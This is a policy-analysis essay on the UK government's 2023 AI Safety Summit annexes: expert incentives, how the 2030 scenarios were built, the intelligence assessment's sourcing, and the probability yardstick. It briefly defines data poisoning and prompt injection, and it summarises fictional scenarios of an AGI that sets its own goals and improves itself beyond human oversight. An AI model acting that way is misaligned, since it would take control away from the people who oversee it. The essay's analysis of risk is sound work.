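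It also argued that the date of AGI might not matter much. A model that was far better than people at a few dangerous tasks but worse at many ordinary ones could do serious harm, even though few people would call it AGI. GO-Science therefore organised Annex A around particular abilities and risks, so most of its conclusions do not depend on when AGI arrives.

### Commercial interests

In paragraph 31 of the UK government's Annex A, GO-Science wrote that many of the people who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in the technology, while independent experts generally could not see how the models worked. It explained in paragraph 32 that companies need investors, who want to hear that a model is powerful and will soon become more so, and users, whose data helps to improve the models. GO-Science judged that these incentives were "highly likely to influence the public and private statements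 from industry figures".

The word "private" matters because GO-Science had itself spent six months collecting private statements from industry figures, and 15 of its 50 named contributors worked for technology companies. By its own reasoning, those incentives had probably affected some of what it heard. But it did not say whether it had given industry opinions less weight, and it did not report the AGI estimates of company staff and independent academics separately. It came closest when it remarked that several people at leading companies thought AGI possible within five to ten years. A few more sentences like that would have let readers allow for the incentives themselves.

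GO-Science could not have ignored the companies, even though they had the strongest motive to exaggerate. Earlier in Annex A, it pointed out that developers may know better than anyone else what their next models will do and when. Having a stake in a forecast also doesn't make it wrong. And a company's incentives can conflict, since one that wants investors to expect a breakthrough may also want to reassure regulators about safety.

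Independent experts can have interests too, though GO-Science did not discuss this. An academic who has spent a career on a different approach to AI may be slow to accept that large language models have overtaken it, and researchers who study a risk may get more funding when governments worry about it. These motives are probably weaker than a stake in a company worth billions, but they are still a reason to ask all experts for their arguments as well as their conclusions.

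### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

GO-Science dealt with so much disagreement by writing scenarios. In Annex A, it explained the method only briefly and promised a longer report "shortly". It published that report, Annex C (*AI 2030 Scenarios*), in 2025, so readers at the summit had the scenarios without most of the explanation of how GO-Science had developed them.

The work started with workshops and desk research. GO-Science drew up a list of 27 factors that were both important to the future of AI and hard to predict, such as how far companies would rely on scarce chips and whether the public would trust AI. It grouped them into five "critical uncertainties" and, for each, described two opposite but plausible outcomes for 2030.

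| Critical uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI improves gradually and only responds to requests, with human oversight | A first AGI acts without human input, sets its own goals and improves itself |
| Ownership, access and constraints | Big technology companies control access, and chips and data are scarce | Start-ups and open-source developers compete, using less computing power |
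| Safety | Safety measures keep up, and people can interpret how models work | Safety measures fall behind, but critical systems use AI anyway |
| Level and distribution of use | AI is part of daily life, and the public mood is positive | AI is less common in daily life, and the public mood is negative |
| Geopolitical context | Countries share resources and align their rules | Countries withhold resources, and conflict disrupts supply chains |

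Choosing one outcome from each row gives a possible future. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. GO-Science narrowed these down with general morphological analysis, a technique for problems with many parts that are hard to measure. Analysts check each pair of outcomes and, if both could not be true in the same world, remove every combination that contains the pair.

If experts thought, for example, that widespread use of AI could not coexist with poor safety, that would rule out 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties could each still go either way (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). There are 40 such pairs to check, which is more than the number of combinations, so the technique saves no work when each uncertainty has only two outcomes. It would save work if each had five, since there would be 3,125 combinations but only 250 pairs. The technique was still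 useful here because analysts had to think about how each outcome would affect the others.

GO-Science called the two-way split unrealistic but said it needed a simple starting point. Each extreme combines several things, so a world where everyone uses AI and most people resent it fits neither end of the row on use. GO-Science partly accepted this criticism in the 2026 edition of the scenarios, where it made job losses a sixth uncertainty to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs.

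The pairwise check left 13 combinations. An expert vote then helped GO-Science choose five that it thought "sufficiently diverse and interesting". In its chapter on the method, GO-Science did not list the pairs it had rejected, the 13 remaining combinations or the results of the vote, so someone who wanted to repeat the exercise would not know the decisions made between the starting point and the final five.

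It is also hard to tell how many outside experts took part. In Annex A, GO-Science cited "over 30 experts from industry and academia", plus officials. In Annex C, it gave a total of more than 70, including people from government, and named 29 outside experts, all of whom had also contributed to Annex A. Six of the 29 worked at Google DeepMind. Neither OpenAI nor Stability AI appears on this shorter list. In the 2026 edition, GO-Science called the group "over 70 experts", which makes it sound more independent than it was.

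The government bodies that helped with the scenarios included GCHQ, the assessments team at the NCSC, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes intelligence assessments for ministers. GO-Science did not say that any classified information shaped the scenarios.

### What the scenarios describe

The five futures, all set in 2030, are:

- *Unpredictable advanced AI*: open-source developers build highly capable AI agents that few people saw coming, and accidents and malicious attacks follow within weeks.
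- *AI disrupts the workforce*: big technology companies sell capable but fairly narrow systems that replace workers in some sectors, which leads to unemployment and a public backlash.
- *AI "Wild West"*: so many people and states use moderately capable systems for fraud, impersonation and spying that the authorities struggle to cope.
- *Advanced AI on a knife edge*: AI has made many people's lives better, but a company then releases what seems to be an AGI, and nobody can be sure that it is safe.
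- *AI disappoints*: progress is slower than expected, investors move on to other technologies and most people feel indifferent to AI.

In Annex C, GO-Science scored each future from 1 to 5 on the five uncertainties. A high score for access means many developers and users have it, and a low score means a few companies control it.

| Score for | Unpredictable | Workforce | Wild West | Knife edge | Disappoints |
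|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

GO-Science wanted variety, so the five scenarios are not the futures that the experts thought most likely. An unlikely future can be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough. GO-Science also reported which outcomes the experts thought went together best, and several of the scenarios contradict those views. The experts linked high capability with control by big companies, which could afford the necessary computing power, but in *Unpredictable advanced AI* the breakthrough comes from open-source developers. They linked low capability with open access and weaker safety, but *AI disappoints* has controlled access and fairly good safety.

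The scores and stories do not always match. *AI disappoints* has the lowest possible score for access, but GO-Science wrote in that scenario's story that slow progress gave open-source developers a chance to catch up.

GO-Science wrote the stories from workshop material, expert feedback and its own judgement, and some details differ between Annex A and Annex C. In the Annex A version of *Unpredictable advanced AI*, intelligence services start to notice terrorist groups *trying* to develop biological weapons with AI. In Annex C, the groups are developing them, and it seems only a matter of time before a plot succeeds. The AGI in *Advanced AI on a knife edge* is also more alarming in Annex C. Cautious testing in Annex A suggests that it may be able to improve itself, while Annex C describes "convincing evidence" that it might do so rapidly. These differences show how much the stories depend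 on the writer's choices, though neither version is wrong, since both are fiction.

Annex C also includes charts of how widely different groups use AI in each scenario. GO-Science explained that it based them on the scenarios' stories, not on any quantitative study.

GO-Science listed the most extreme possibilities separately from the five scenarios, as "wildcards". One is a superintelligence that improves itself until it surpasses all humans at every task. GO-Science considered this possible but not likely by 2030, and suggested that policymakers test their plans against it as a sudden shock.

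Another team using the same technique could easily have ended up with five different scenarios. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, also combined expert consultation with morphological analysis and arrived at five scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank where they work, wrote that it was presenting a record of how it had combined such tools with expert judgement, not a "universally replicable method". That description would also suit GO-Science's scenarios. Morphological analysis makes people consider combinations they might have overlooked, but they still have to decide which uncertainties matter, which pairs make sense and which of the remaining combinations are interesting.

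### Why none of the futures is good

GO-Science ruled out good outcomes by leaving new UK government policies out of the scenarios and excluding any future that was "largely benign or favourable".

The first choice makes sense because GO-Science meant officials to ask how a proposed policy would fare in each future. For example, a rule might require companies to let the government test their most powerful models before release. In *Advanced AI on a knife edge*, where a few large companies lead, the government would know whom to inspect. In *Unpredictable advanced AI*, the rule might achieve little, because the dangerous systems come from open-source developers, perhaps abroad, and anyone can adapt them after release. If GO-Science had written such a rule into the scenarios, officials could not have seen what difference it would make.

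All five scenarios assume that the UK government would do nothing to influence AI before 2030, which GO-Science itself called "implausible" in Annex C. They show what might go wrong without new British policies, rather than what GO-Science expected to happen.

The second choice is harder to justify. GO-Science reasoned that most of its experts thought government action necessary to deal fully with the risks, so a future without such action could not be a good one. But a future can be mostly good without dealing fully with every risk. Other countries might pass effective laws, or companies might make their products safer to win customers. The experts seem to have found a fairly good future believable. They thought widespread use of AI fitted best with strong safety, global cooperation and control by large companies. The original 32 combinations include this one with either high or low capability,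 and it sounds much better than any of the five futures GO-Science chose.

This choice narrowed the range of futures the scenarios cover. Half of the 32 combinations include a high level of global cooperation, but no scenario scores above 3 for it.

In the 2026 edition, GO-Science again left out new UK policies but added a scenario called *Augmented Growth* to give "a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities". This shows that the earlier edition could also have included a better future without new UK policies. In the scenario, international standards keep most AI systems secure, people remain involved in most tasks and the economy booms. Officials still have problems to solve, because some workers lose their jobs and governments find it hard to check whether other countries are following the standards.

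The scenarios probably made AI seem more dangerous to readers in 2023 than the experts had said it was. GO-Science warned readers that scenarios are not predictions and that better futures were possible. But all five scenarios included serious trouble, so someone who read them in a row could easily conclude that serious trouble was likely, and some newspapers reported them as warnings. GO-Science did not estimate how likely any of them was. It called them "plausible", meaning that its experts generally felt they could happen, though some experts thought the outcomes in *Advanced AI on a knife edge* implausible by 2030.

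Annex C has a section on what a good future might look like, with better public services, faster medical research and more free time. It would have helped to balance the five scenarios, but it did not appear until 2025. The only positive material in Annex A is a few sentences about opportunities and some hopeful details within the scenarios, such as the shorter working weeks in *Advanced AI on a knife edge*.

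The research company Thinks ran workshops on the scenarios for GO-Science with 32 members of the public in three places. Each person attended one session in person and one online. The organisers told participants that the scenarios focused on risks by design, and repeated this during the session. Participants still found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits. They thought *Unpredictable advanced AI* largely plausible, and some felt it was "already starting to happen".

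GO-Science accepted that its choice of scenarios had probably influenced these reactions. It also noted that participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw the scenarios, so the scenarios cannot explain all of the concern. To measure the effect, Thinks would have needed a second group that read a more balanced set of scenarios. GO-Science said it had run the exercise faster and on a smaller scale than it would have liked.

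The participants' favourite scenario was *AI disappoints*. One of them explained that in it "society is still here, and jobs are still here". They still wanted AI to be useful, and some suggested relaxing that scenario's safety measures a little to get more out of it. GO-Science had not offered them a scenario in which AI succeeded and nothing went badly wrong, so policymakers cannot conclude from this choice that the participants wanted AI to fail.

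## What the intelligence assessment says and what readers can check

GO-Science gave no probabilities for its five scenarios. Annex B consists mostly of short forecasts and has no scenarios. Many of the forecasts include a phrase such as "highly likely" or "unlikely". Readers can learn in a few minutes what the government expected to happen, but the annex explains very little of the reasoning behind its forecasts.

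### What the government expected by 2025

The UK government's central forecast was that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than create new ones, but would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. For example, fraudsters pretended to be banks long before ChatGPT, but a language model lets one person write many more convincing messages in a day.

The government sorted the risks into three overlapping domains.

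| Domain | Examples | Forecast to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Cyberattacks, fraud, impersonation, child sexual abuse images | The most likely risks, with the highest impact |
| Political and societal | Deepfakes, disinformation, manipulation of public opinion | Increasingly likely, and becoming as significant as digital risks |
| Physical | Failures of, or attacks on, AI in infrastructure and buildings | Likely to rise as more physical systems use AI |

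It is hard to tell how the government ranked digital and political risks. It expected digital risks to have the highest impact up to 2025, but it also expected political risks to become as significant in the same period. Both could be true if political risks caught up only at the end. The government did not explain how it would compare different kinds of harm, such as a bank fraud and a faked speech. It also went beyond the 2025 limit in places, writing for example that synthetic media could make up a large proportion of online content by 2026.

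The government's list includes both existing risks that AI makes worse and new attacks on AI systems themselves. An attacker might corrupt the data that a model learns from (data poisoning), or insert instructions into text that the model reads so that it does what the attacker wants (prompt injection). These weaknesses matter more as critical infrastructure relies more on AI.

Other harms on the list could happen without an attacker. A large organisation might use AI carelessly and leak private data, or act on a wrong answer, and the failure could spread to other organisations. The government also warned that important services could come to depend on a few AI suppliers.

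### Criminals, terrorists and weapons

The government thought it highly likely that criminals would adopt generative AI at the same pace as the general population, with a few adopting it early. It expected them to commit more frequent and more sophisticated fraud, impersonation, ransomware attacks and data theft, and to use AI for voice cloning and child sexual abuse images. It thought they were less likely to succeed in creating new kinds of malware. Most people would have guessed the forecast about pace without access to intelligence. It may still rest on good evidence about what criminals were doing, but readers cannot tell whether it does.

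The government expected AI to help hackers but judged that it was unlikely to automate hacking fully by 2025. Generative AI could tailor phishing messages to their targets and copy existing malware. Experiments in using it to find security flaws or avoid detection were much less advanced.

In a broader forecast about terrorists, the government wrote that generative AI had "the potential to enhance" propaganda, radicalisation, recruitment, funding, weapons development and attack planning. It did not say which of these AI would help most, although writing propaganda and developing a weapon are very different tasks. It thought that dependence on physical supply chains would almost certainly remain an obstacle to sophisticated physical attacks.

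The government was similarly general about what it called "weapon instruction". It said violent groups could use generative AI to assemble knowledge about physical attacks, including attacks with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. AI companies were building safeguards against this, but some worked better than others. Attackers would still need components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing something and find hard to write down. The government added that these barriers had been falling and that AI could make them fall faster. It did not estimate how fast they were falling or how likely AI was to speed this up.

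Open-source models worried the government because so many people could obtain them, including models without effective safeguards. It expected these models to improve but thought them highly unlikely to overtake the leading commercial models by 2025. In Annex A, GO-Science reported a similar view from its experts. A chart in Annex B gives some support to the idea that companies would stay in the lead. Academic teams working alone built 80 of the chart's 110 notable AI systems from 2002 to 2014, but none of its 21 from 2022. Companies built 20 of those 21 alone and one with academics.

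The government warned of "technological surprise" and thought it almost certain that threats it had not anticipated would emerge. The warning is sensible, but such a forecast is nearly impossible to get wrong.

Annex B also excludes the risks of military uses of AI, and the government gave no specific reason for the exclusion. The exclusion need not cover spying, cyberattacks or propaganda by hostile states, yet the section on threat actors does not mention foreign governments. It covers criminals, terrorists, political activists and people acting alone. The text names no hostile country, criminal gang, terrorist group or past attack.

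Officials can be more specific than this in public. The Intelligence and Security Committee is a group of MPs and peers that oversees the intelligence agencies. Its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) includes a threat assessment that describes cyber threats from Russia, China and Iran. It also states that many hostile states and cyber criminals are already using AI to increase the number and impact of their attacks. Secret intelligence should have a lot to add about hostile states, so their absence from Annex B makes it harder to see what the intelligence contributed.

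### How analysts produce an assessment

In the UK, some organisations collect intelligence and others assess it. The Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO) and GCHQ commissioned a study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), which describes a simplified four-stage process. Decision-makers set out what they need to know. The intelligence agencies (MI5, MI6 and GCHQ) collect information. Assessment bodies such as the JIO combine it with everything else available and judge what it means. They then send the finished assessment to the decision-makers. In practice the stages overlap, and people go back and forth between them.

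Separating collection from assessment is useful because an agency may overrate a report it worked hard to obtain. An analyst elsewhere can compare that report with others and with public information.

The finished product is called an all-source assessment because analysts may use any relevant information, secret or not. The Joint Intelligence Organisation says its material is sometimes secret intelligence and "often" comes from open sources such as the media and think tanks. It also consults diplomats, academics, companies and foreign partners. It compares analysis to fitting a jigsaw together, and assessment to understanding the whole picture when some pieces are missing.

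According to the Intelligence and Security Committee, the JIO had only 116 staff in March 2024, when GCHQ had about 7,500. Its assessments usually go to the Joint Intelligence Committee, where senior people from across government review and endorse them. Ministers therefore receive one agreed view instead of competing reports from several agencies.

This system failed badly before the 2003 Iraq war. Lord Butler's 2004 review examined the intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which had been central to the government's case for war. Hughes and colleagues explain that Butler found several of the Joint Intelligence Committee's key judgements had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them. He wanted analysts to say how reliable their sources were, separate facts from interpretation and speculation, and welcome challenge. Sir John Chilcot's 2016 report on the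 war added that decision-makers must understand how strong the evidence is.

In response to the Butler review, the government created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose team sets standards for analysts across government. PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* (2023) came out six months before Annex B. It tells analysts to resist pressure to shape an assessment around a policy, to test competing explanations and to make forecasts that events could prove wrong. They must also keep a fully referenced copy of each assessment so that others can audit it.

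A published version may leave out a good deal, because officials remove details that would reveal the agencies' targets, methods, sources or capabilities. The Intelligence and Security Committee marks each cut in its own reports with three asterisks, which appear in place of GCHQ's budget, for example. Annex B has no such marks. The government has not explained whether officials removed nothing, rewrote a longer secret paper, or wrote the annex for the public from the start.

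### Who wrote Annex B

As far as the public record shows, no government body has said it wrote Annex B, the UK government's *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*. The government's press release credits Annex A to GO-Science but describes Annex B only as a report "drawing on sources including intelligence assessments". The PDF of Annex B doesn't name an author either.

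In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) went further than the press release. He called the paper "an assessment by the UK intelligence communities" and described publication as a "highly unusual step", but he did not name an organisation. Annex B describes the paper differently, listing intelligence assessments as one source among several. A paper can draw on intelligence assessments without being one.

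Annex B includes the chart that British intelligence analysts use to tie phrases such as "highly likely" to percentages. This suggests that someone familiar with their methods worked on the annex, but it does not show who. The government has more than 1,700 intelligence analysts, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, and anyone could have copied the chart because it is public.

GCHQ told the Intelligence and Security Committee that one of its achievements was helping DSIT and the AI Taskforce to plan and deliver the summit, but this doesn't show it wrote one of the background papers. The Independent's *Watch live* (2023) attributed Annex B's forecasts about terrorism to GO-Science, although the government had credited GO-Science only with Annex A.

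A security organisation can put its name on a public assessment, as the NCSC did after the summit with *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which is labelled "An NCSC assessment". When readers know which organisation wrote an assessment, they can check how that organisation's earlier forecasts turned out, and they know whom to ask when something is unclear.

Who wrote Annex B also affects oversight. The Intelligence and Security Committee oversees seven organisations, including the JIO and GCHQ, but not DSIT. In its annual report, the committee complained of a "worrying lack of oversight" of security and intelligence work in other policy departments. The committee can ask to see the evidence for Annex B if the JIO wrote it, but might not have the authority to do so if a team in DSIT did.

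### What readers can check

The government described its evidence in one sentence, which listed existing and novel research, intelligence assessments, expert insights and open sources. These categories overlap, since most published research is also an open source. The government did not name the experts or cite any of the research.

"Intelligence assessments" refers to finished judgements, not to intercepted messages or reports from agents. Analysts use all kinds of material, so those judgements may rest partly on journal articles and news reports. Even if a sentence in Annex B came from an intelligence assessment, the evidence behind it might be public.

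PHIA's standards offer a useful test, because they describe what a good assessment should tell its readers and what analysts should record.

| PHIA's standard | What appears in Annex B |
|---|---|
| Summarise the key judgements | A summary of seven points |
| Use and explain standard terms for probability | A chart explains the terms, but many forecasts rely on "could" or "can" |
| Separate judgements that rest on information from those that rest only on assumptions | Nothing |
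| Rate the quality of the evidence and analysis | Nothing |
| Identify the most important sources and the main gaps | One general list of sources; a warning that governments cannot fully see companies' progress |
| Include contrary information where it matters | One remark that experts disagree about the path to AGI |
| Footnote the main evidence for each judgement | Nothing |

Annex B may meet PHIA's standards even though it has no footnotes. PHIA asks analysts to keep a fully referenced copy for audit, which can stay secret, so officials may have a version with a reference for every sentence. It is also unclear whether the standards applied, since they cover people who do all-source assessment and the public doesn't know who wrote this paper.

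The missing confidence ratings are a more serious weakness, because a rating can usually be published without revealing a source. An analyst might call something highly likely because of fifty police reports or one plausible rumour. The probability is the same, but the forecast based on a rumour deserves less confidence, and a reader should be much readier to abandon it. The government wrote that criminals were highly likely to adopt AI at the same pace as the general population, but it did not indicate which kind of evidence it had.

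Readers can check the government's statement that AI tools had already proved capable of persuading people on political issues, because the main paper describes a published experiment that supports it. They can also compare the numbers of users and research teams in the charts with public data.

Such checks reveal at least one mistake. The UK government's written description of a chart has the computing power used to train AI systems rising from about 0.1 petaflops (100 trillion calculations per second) to over 10 billion calculations per second, which is actually a fall. The writer probably left out a second "peta". "Per second" also looks wrong, because it measures a computer's speed, not the total calculation used to train a model. The mistake does not affect the forecasts, and readers could find it only because the numbers were published.

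Readers cannot check the forecasts about criminals and terrorists. They may find them plausible, but they cannot learn how many cases the analysts looked at, when they looked, or whether any evidence counted against the forecasts.

### Whether to trust evidence that nobody outside can see

The best reason to take Annex B seriously is that intelligence agencies can learn things that academics cannot. A researcher can test whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers but has little chance of finding out whether a terrorist group has tried to use one. Groups that plan attacks hide what they are doing, and an agency that published what it knew might lose its source. Official assessments limited to public evidence would leave out some of the most relevant information.

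Secrecy causes the same difficulty for independent scientists. The 2025 International AI Safety Report found biological and chemical risks difficult to assess because "much of the relevant research is classified", as quoted in the trade publication Professional Security.

Professional standards are another reason, because analysts have training, written rules and colleagues who review their work. The UK government's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, updated in January 2025, requires senior analysts to make sure that someone could replicate an assessment "if necessary", as did the 2023 edition. Only people with security clearance could carry out this kind of replication.

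The forecasts are also fairly restrained, which suggests the government wasn't only trying to frighten people. It stressed supply chains and tacit knowledge as obstacles, called fully automated hacking unlikely, and warned that "disproportionate public anxiety" could stop people from benefiting from AI.

Reputation is a weaker reason than usual to trust this assessment. An assessment body normally has a reason to be careful, because ministers will stop trusting it if it keeps making bad forecasts, but an anonymous paper puts no particular organisation's reputation at risk. And after Iraq, few readers will accept a judgement just because it comes from the intelligence community.

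The public also can't assume that Parliament has checked the evidence. The Intelligence and Security Committee has access to highly classified material, but it reported that problems with its remit, staffing and governance had left it unable to do its legal duties at times between April 2023 and March 2025. Annex B came out in that period. The committee did not exist for more than six months of 2024, between the dissolution of Parliament and the appointment of new members.

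Readers also could not tell whether the government had released its assessments selectively. It published Annex B days before hosting a summit on AI safety, so it had a reason to show that the subject was urgent. There is no evidence that it withheld a more reassuring or more alarming assessment. But publication was, in Sunak's words, highly unusual, so readers had no regular series of assessments to compare this one with.

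The secret material also may not have added much. In December 2023, Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023), who work with a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, reached many of the same conclusions in *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, using public literature and interviews with more than 50 experts. They found that generative AI mostly amplified existing risks, and they sorted deliberate threats into digital, physical and political ones. They also saw a "significant technical leap" between asking a chatbot about chemical or biological weapons and making lethal materials. Unlike Annex B, their report has named authors, a description of its method and footnotes.

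Their study shows that someone could support most of Annex B's general claims without citing anything secret. It was not a fully independent check, because it came out about six weeks after Annex B and the people they interviewed included government experts, who may have known the official view or helped to form it.

Janjeva and colleagues were more open about what they did not know. They recommended that the Home Office and counter-terrorism police commission research to build "a more rigorous evidence base" on how terrorists use generative AI. Annex B lists six ways AI might help terrorists without indicating how strong the evidence is for any of them. The agencies may have had better information than the researchers, or the list may have been a set of reasonable guesses.

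Trust in Annex B should therefore depend on the claim. Published research is a better guide to what AI models could do and whether open-source models would catch up. The government admitted that it was highly likely to lack full insight into companies' progress, so its access to secret information was probably little help on these questions. Annex B deserves some weight on what criminals and terrorists were doing, as the opinion of people who may have seen evidence that others had not. It is better to quote its forecasts as the government's judgement than as something that intelligence has shown.

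The government could have met many of these objections without exposing a source by naming the organisation responsible, citing the public research and giving a confidence rating for each main judgement. Marking the judgements that relied on secret material would have been riskier. The Intelligence and Security Committee withholds each agency's budget because adversaries could use the figures to work out where the agencies concentrate their efforts. A list of the AI threats on which Britain had secret evidence might help them in a similar way. But the paper is so general, and names no hostile state or group, that such a list would probably have been of little use to anyone.

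## What the probability words mean

British intelligence analysts give words such as "likely" and "highly unlikely" fixed ranges of probability. The government printed the chart of these ranges, called the probability yardstick, near the end of both Annex A and Annex B.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
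| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

Some of these numbers are higher than readers might expect. The government wrote that generative AI was "unlikely" to fully automate hacking by 2025, which on the yardstick means a chance of between one in four and about one in three.

The ranges cover only 70 of the 100 percentage points, with a five-point gap between each range and the next. Defence Intelligence (2023), the military organisation that developed the first yardstick in the early 2000s, said the gaps are there "to avoid a false impression of accuracy". If the ranges met at 20%, an analyst would have to call an event "highly unlikely" at 19% and "unlikely" at 21%, although nobody can estimate the chance of a terrorist attack that finely. The gaps don't completely solve the problem, because an analyst whose best estimate is 22% still has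 to choose a term.

PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives a slightly different version of the scale, in which most of the limits are approximate. "Remote chance" starts just above 0% and "almost certain" stops just below 100%, so no term means impossible or certain. PHIA explains that analysts use words because a figure such as 55% would look too precise for judgements that mostly don't come from quantitative data.

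### Probability and confidence

The same probability can rest on strong or weak evidence, such as fifty police reports or a single rumour. PHIA therefore rates confidence separately, as high, moderate or low. Analysts choose a rating by considering how good their information is, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. Annex A, like Annex B, has no confidence ratings. AI was changing so fast in 2023 that even a forecast based on good information about criminals might have deserved only moderate confidence.

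### How readers understand the words

PHIA says the terms match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. A large online quiz suggests this is true of only some terms. Kucharski, in *CAPphrase*, asked people to give a probability for each of 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the following figures from 5,174 people's answers.

| Phrase | Yardstick | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
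|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | 5% | 1–20% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 5% | 1–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 20% | 5–30% |
| Could happen | None | 40% | 15–60% |
| May happen | None | 40% | 20–60% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | 60% | 25–80% |
| Likely | 55–75% | 75% | 60–85% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 90% | 75–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | 95% | 90–99% |

The median answers for "likely", "highly likely" and "almost certain" fall within the official ranges. But participants saw almost no difference between "highly unlikely" and "remote chance", and they disagreed more about "realistic possibility" than about any other phrase. The participants were volunteers, mostly native English speakers, who saw each phrase by itself, so officials reading a full report may interpret the phrases differently.

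Printing a chart helps less than one might hope. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 people eight sentences from American intelligence reports, each with a phrase such as "very unlikely". They asked for the lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each phrase might have been meant to convey, then compared each person's range with the official American one. For example, an answer of 1–15% and an official range of 5–20% share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of about 53%.

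The average overlap was 32% without a guide. With a link to a table of the official ranges, it rose only to 39%, partly because fewer than half of the people opened the table. The overlap was 66% when the numbers appeared in brackets straight after each phrase.

Climate scientists have the same difficulty. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested phrases from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) on people in 24 countries. The IPCC uses "very likely" for a probability of more than 90%, but according to Fordham Now, a university news site, the vast majority of participants took it to mean around 70%. Adding numbers to the words doubled the rate of correct answers for the most extreme terms.

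The annexes resemble the version of Wintle and colleagues' experiment that used a separate table. A reader of Annex A sees "highly unlikely" in the summary but does not reach the yardstick until after paragraph 132. In the main paper, DSIT used phrases such as "almost certainly" and "highly likely" without printing the yardstick. When it called an improvement in attackers' information-gathering "highly likely", it may have meant 80–90% or been using the words as people do in conversation.

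### Forecasts with and without a probability

Terms from the yardstick appear 24 times in Annex B. Ten of these are "almost certainly", and in three of those cases the prediction is only that unanticipated threats or risks will emerge. Many other sentences use "could", "may", "can" or "has the potential to", which are not on the yardstick and do not indicate how likely something is.

| Forecast in Annex B | Wording | Probability |
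|---|---|---|
| Less skilled attackers carry out attacks that were previously beyond them | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
| Fraud, ransomware and child sexual abuse images become more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Physical security risks rise | Likely | 55–75% |
| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025 | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Terrorists improve their weapons development and attack planning | Has the potential to | None |
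| Barriers to chemical, biological and radiological attacks fall faster | Could | None |
| One organisation's misuse of AI causes cascading failures | Could | None |
| Synthetic media make up a large share of online content by 2026 | Could | None |
| Critical services rely too much on fragile supply chains | May | None |

Several of the most alarming statements are in the lower half of this table. The government's list of the six "most significant risks" contains only one term from the yardstick, in the reassuring statement that full automation of hacking is "unlikely". In the paragraph on terrorists, the government gave no probability that AI would help them develop weapons. It used "almost certainly" there only to describe physical supply chains as an obstacle.

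The government also attached probabilities to worrying forecasts, and those about crime and less skilled attackers got some of the highest on the scale. A likely reason it gave probabilities for some forecasts and not others is that it knew more about fraud, which happens every day, than about terrorists using AI to build weapons, which had few if any precedents.

A forecast that uses "could" is almost impossible to get wrong. If no terrorist group uses AI to develop a weapon, it is still true that AI had the potential to help one. So that events can prove a forecast wrong, PHIA (2025) asks for a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. A testable version might read: "A terrorist group is unlikely to use generative AI to develop a chemical weapon by the end of 2025." The government may not have believed this particular forecast.

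Readers may also assign their own probability to "could". In Kucharski's quiz, the median answer for "could happen" was 40%, the bottom of the range for "realistic possibility". The quiz required a number, and people reading a government report may never think of one. But anyone who reads "could" as about a 40% chance will get a much more definite forecast about terrorist weapons than the government made.

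Words like "can" and "could" are useful for describing what a tool is able to do, as in "Generative AI can be used to". Officials need to know this even when they can't predict who will use the tool. Teigen (2022) points out in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* that IPCC reports also use both words repeatedly, despite having an official scale. But when analysts have too little evidence to choose a range, it would be clearer to write that they don't know how likely the event is.

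Two other kinds of wording in Annex B are hard to translate into probabilities. The central forecast, that AI was "more likely" to amplify existing risks than create new ones, compares two outcomes without giving the probability of either. The government also sometimes wrote that something "will" happen. In the summary, AI "will increase sharply the speed and scale of some threats", while in the conclusions it will "almost certainly" increase the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. The government probably meant the same thing both times, although only "almost certainly" leaves room for doubt.

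### How unlikely is "highly unlikely"?

The wording matters most in the passage of the UK government's Annex A about whether AI could threaten humanity's survival. GO-Science wrote in the summary that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if it were misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled. It added that many experts saw this as "highly unlikely". In a note, it defined existential risk as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse.

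The yardstick in the same document defines "highly unlikely" as a 10–20% chance, so the sentence would mean that many experts put the chance of extinction or collapse in that range. GO-Science introduced the sentence with "However", as a reason to worry less, though few people would find a chance that high reassuring.

In paragraph 87, GO-Science described what appears to be the same opinion differently, writing that many experts considered it a risk with "very low likelihood and few plausible routes to being realised". "Very low likelihood" is not a yardstick term, but it is much closer to "remote chance" (0–5%) than to a range that goes up to 20%.

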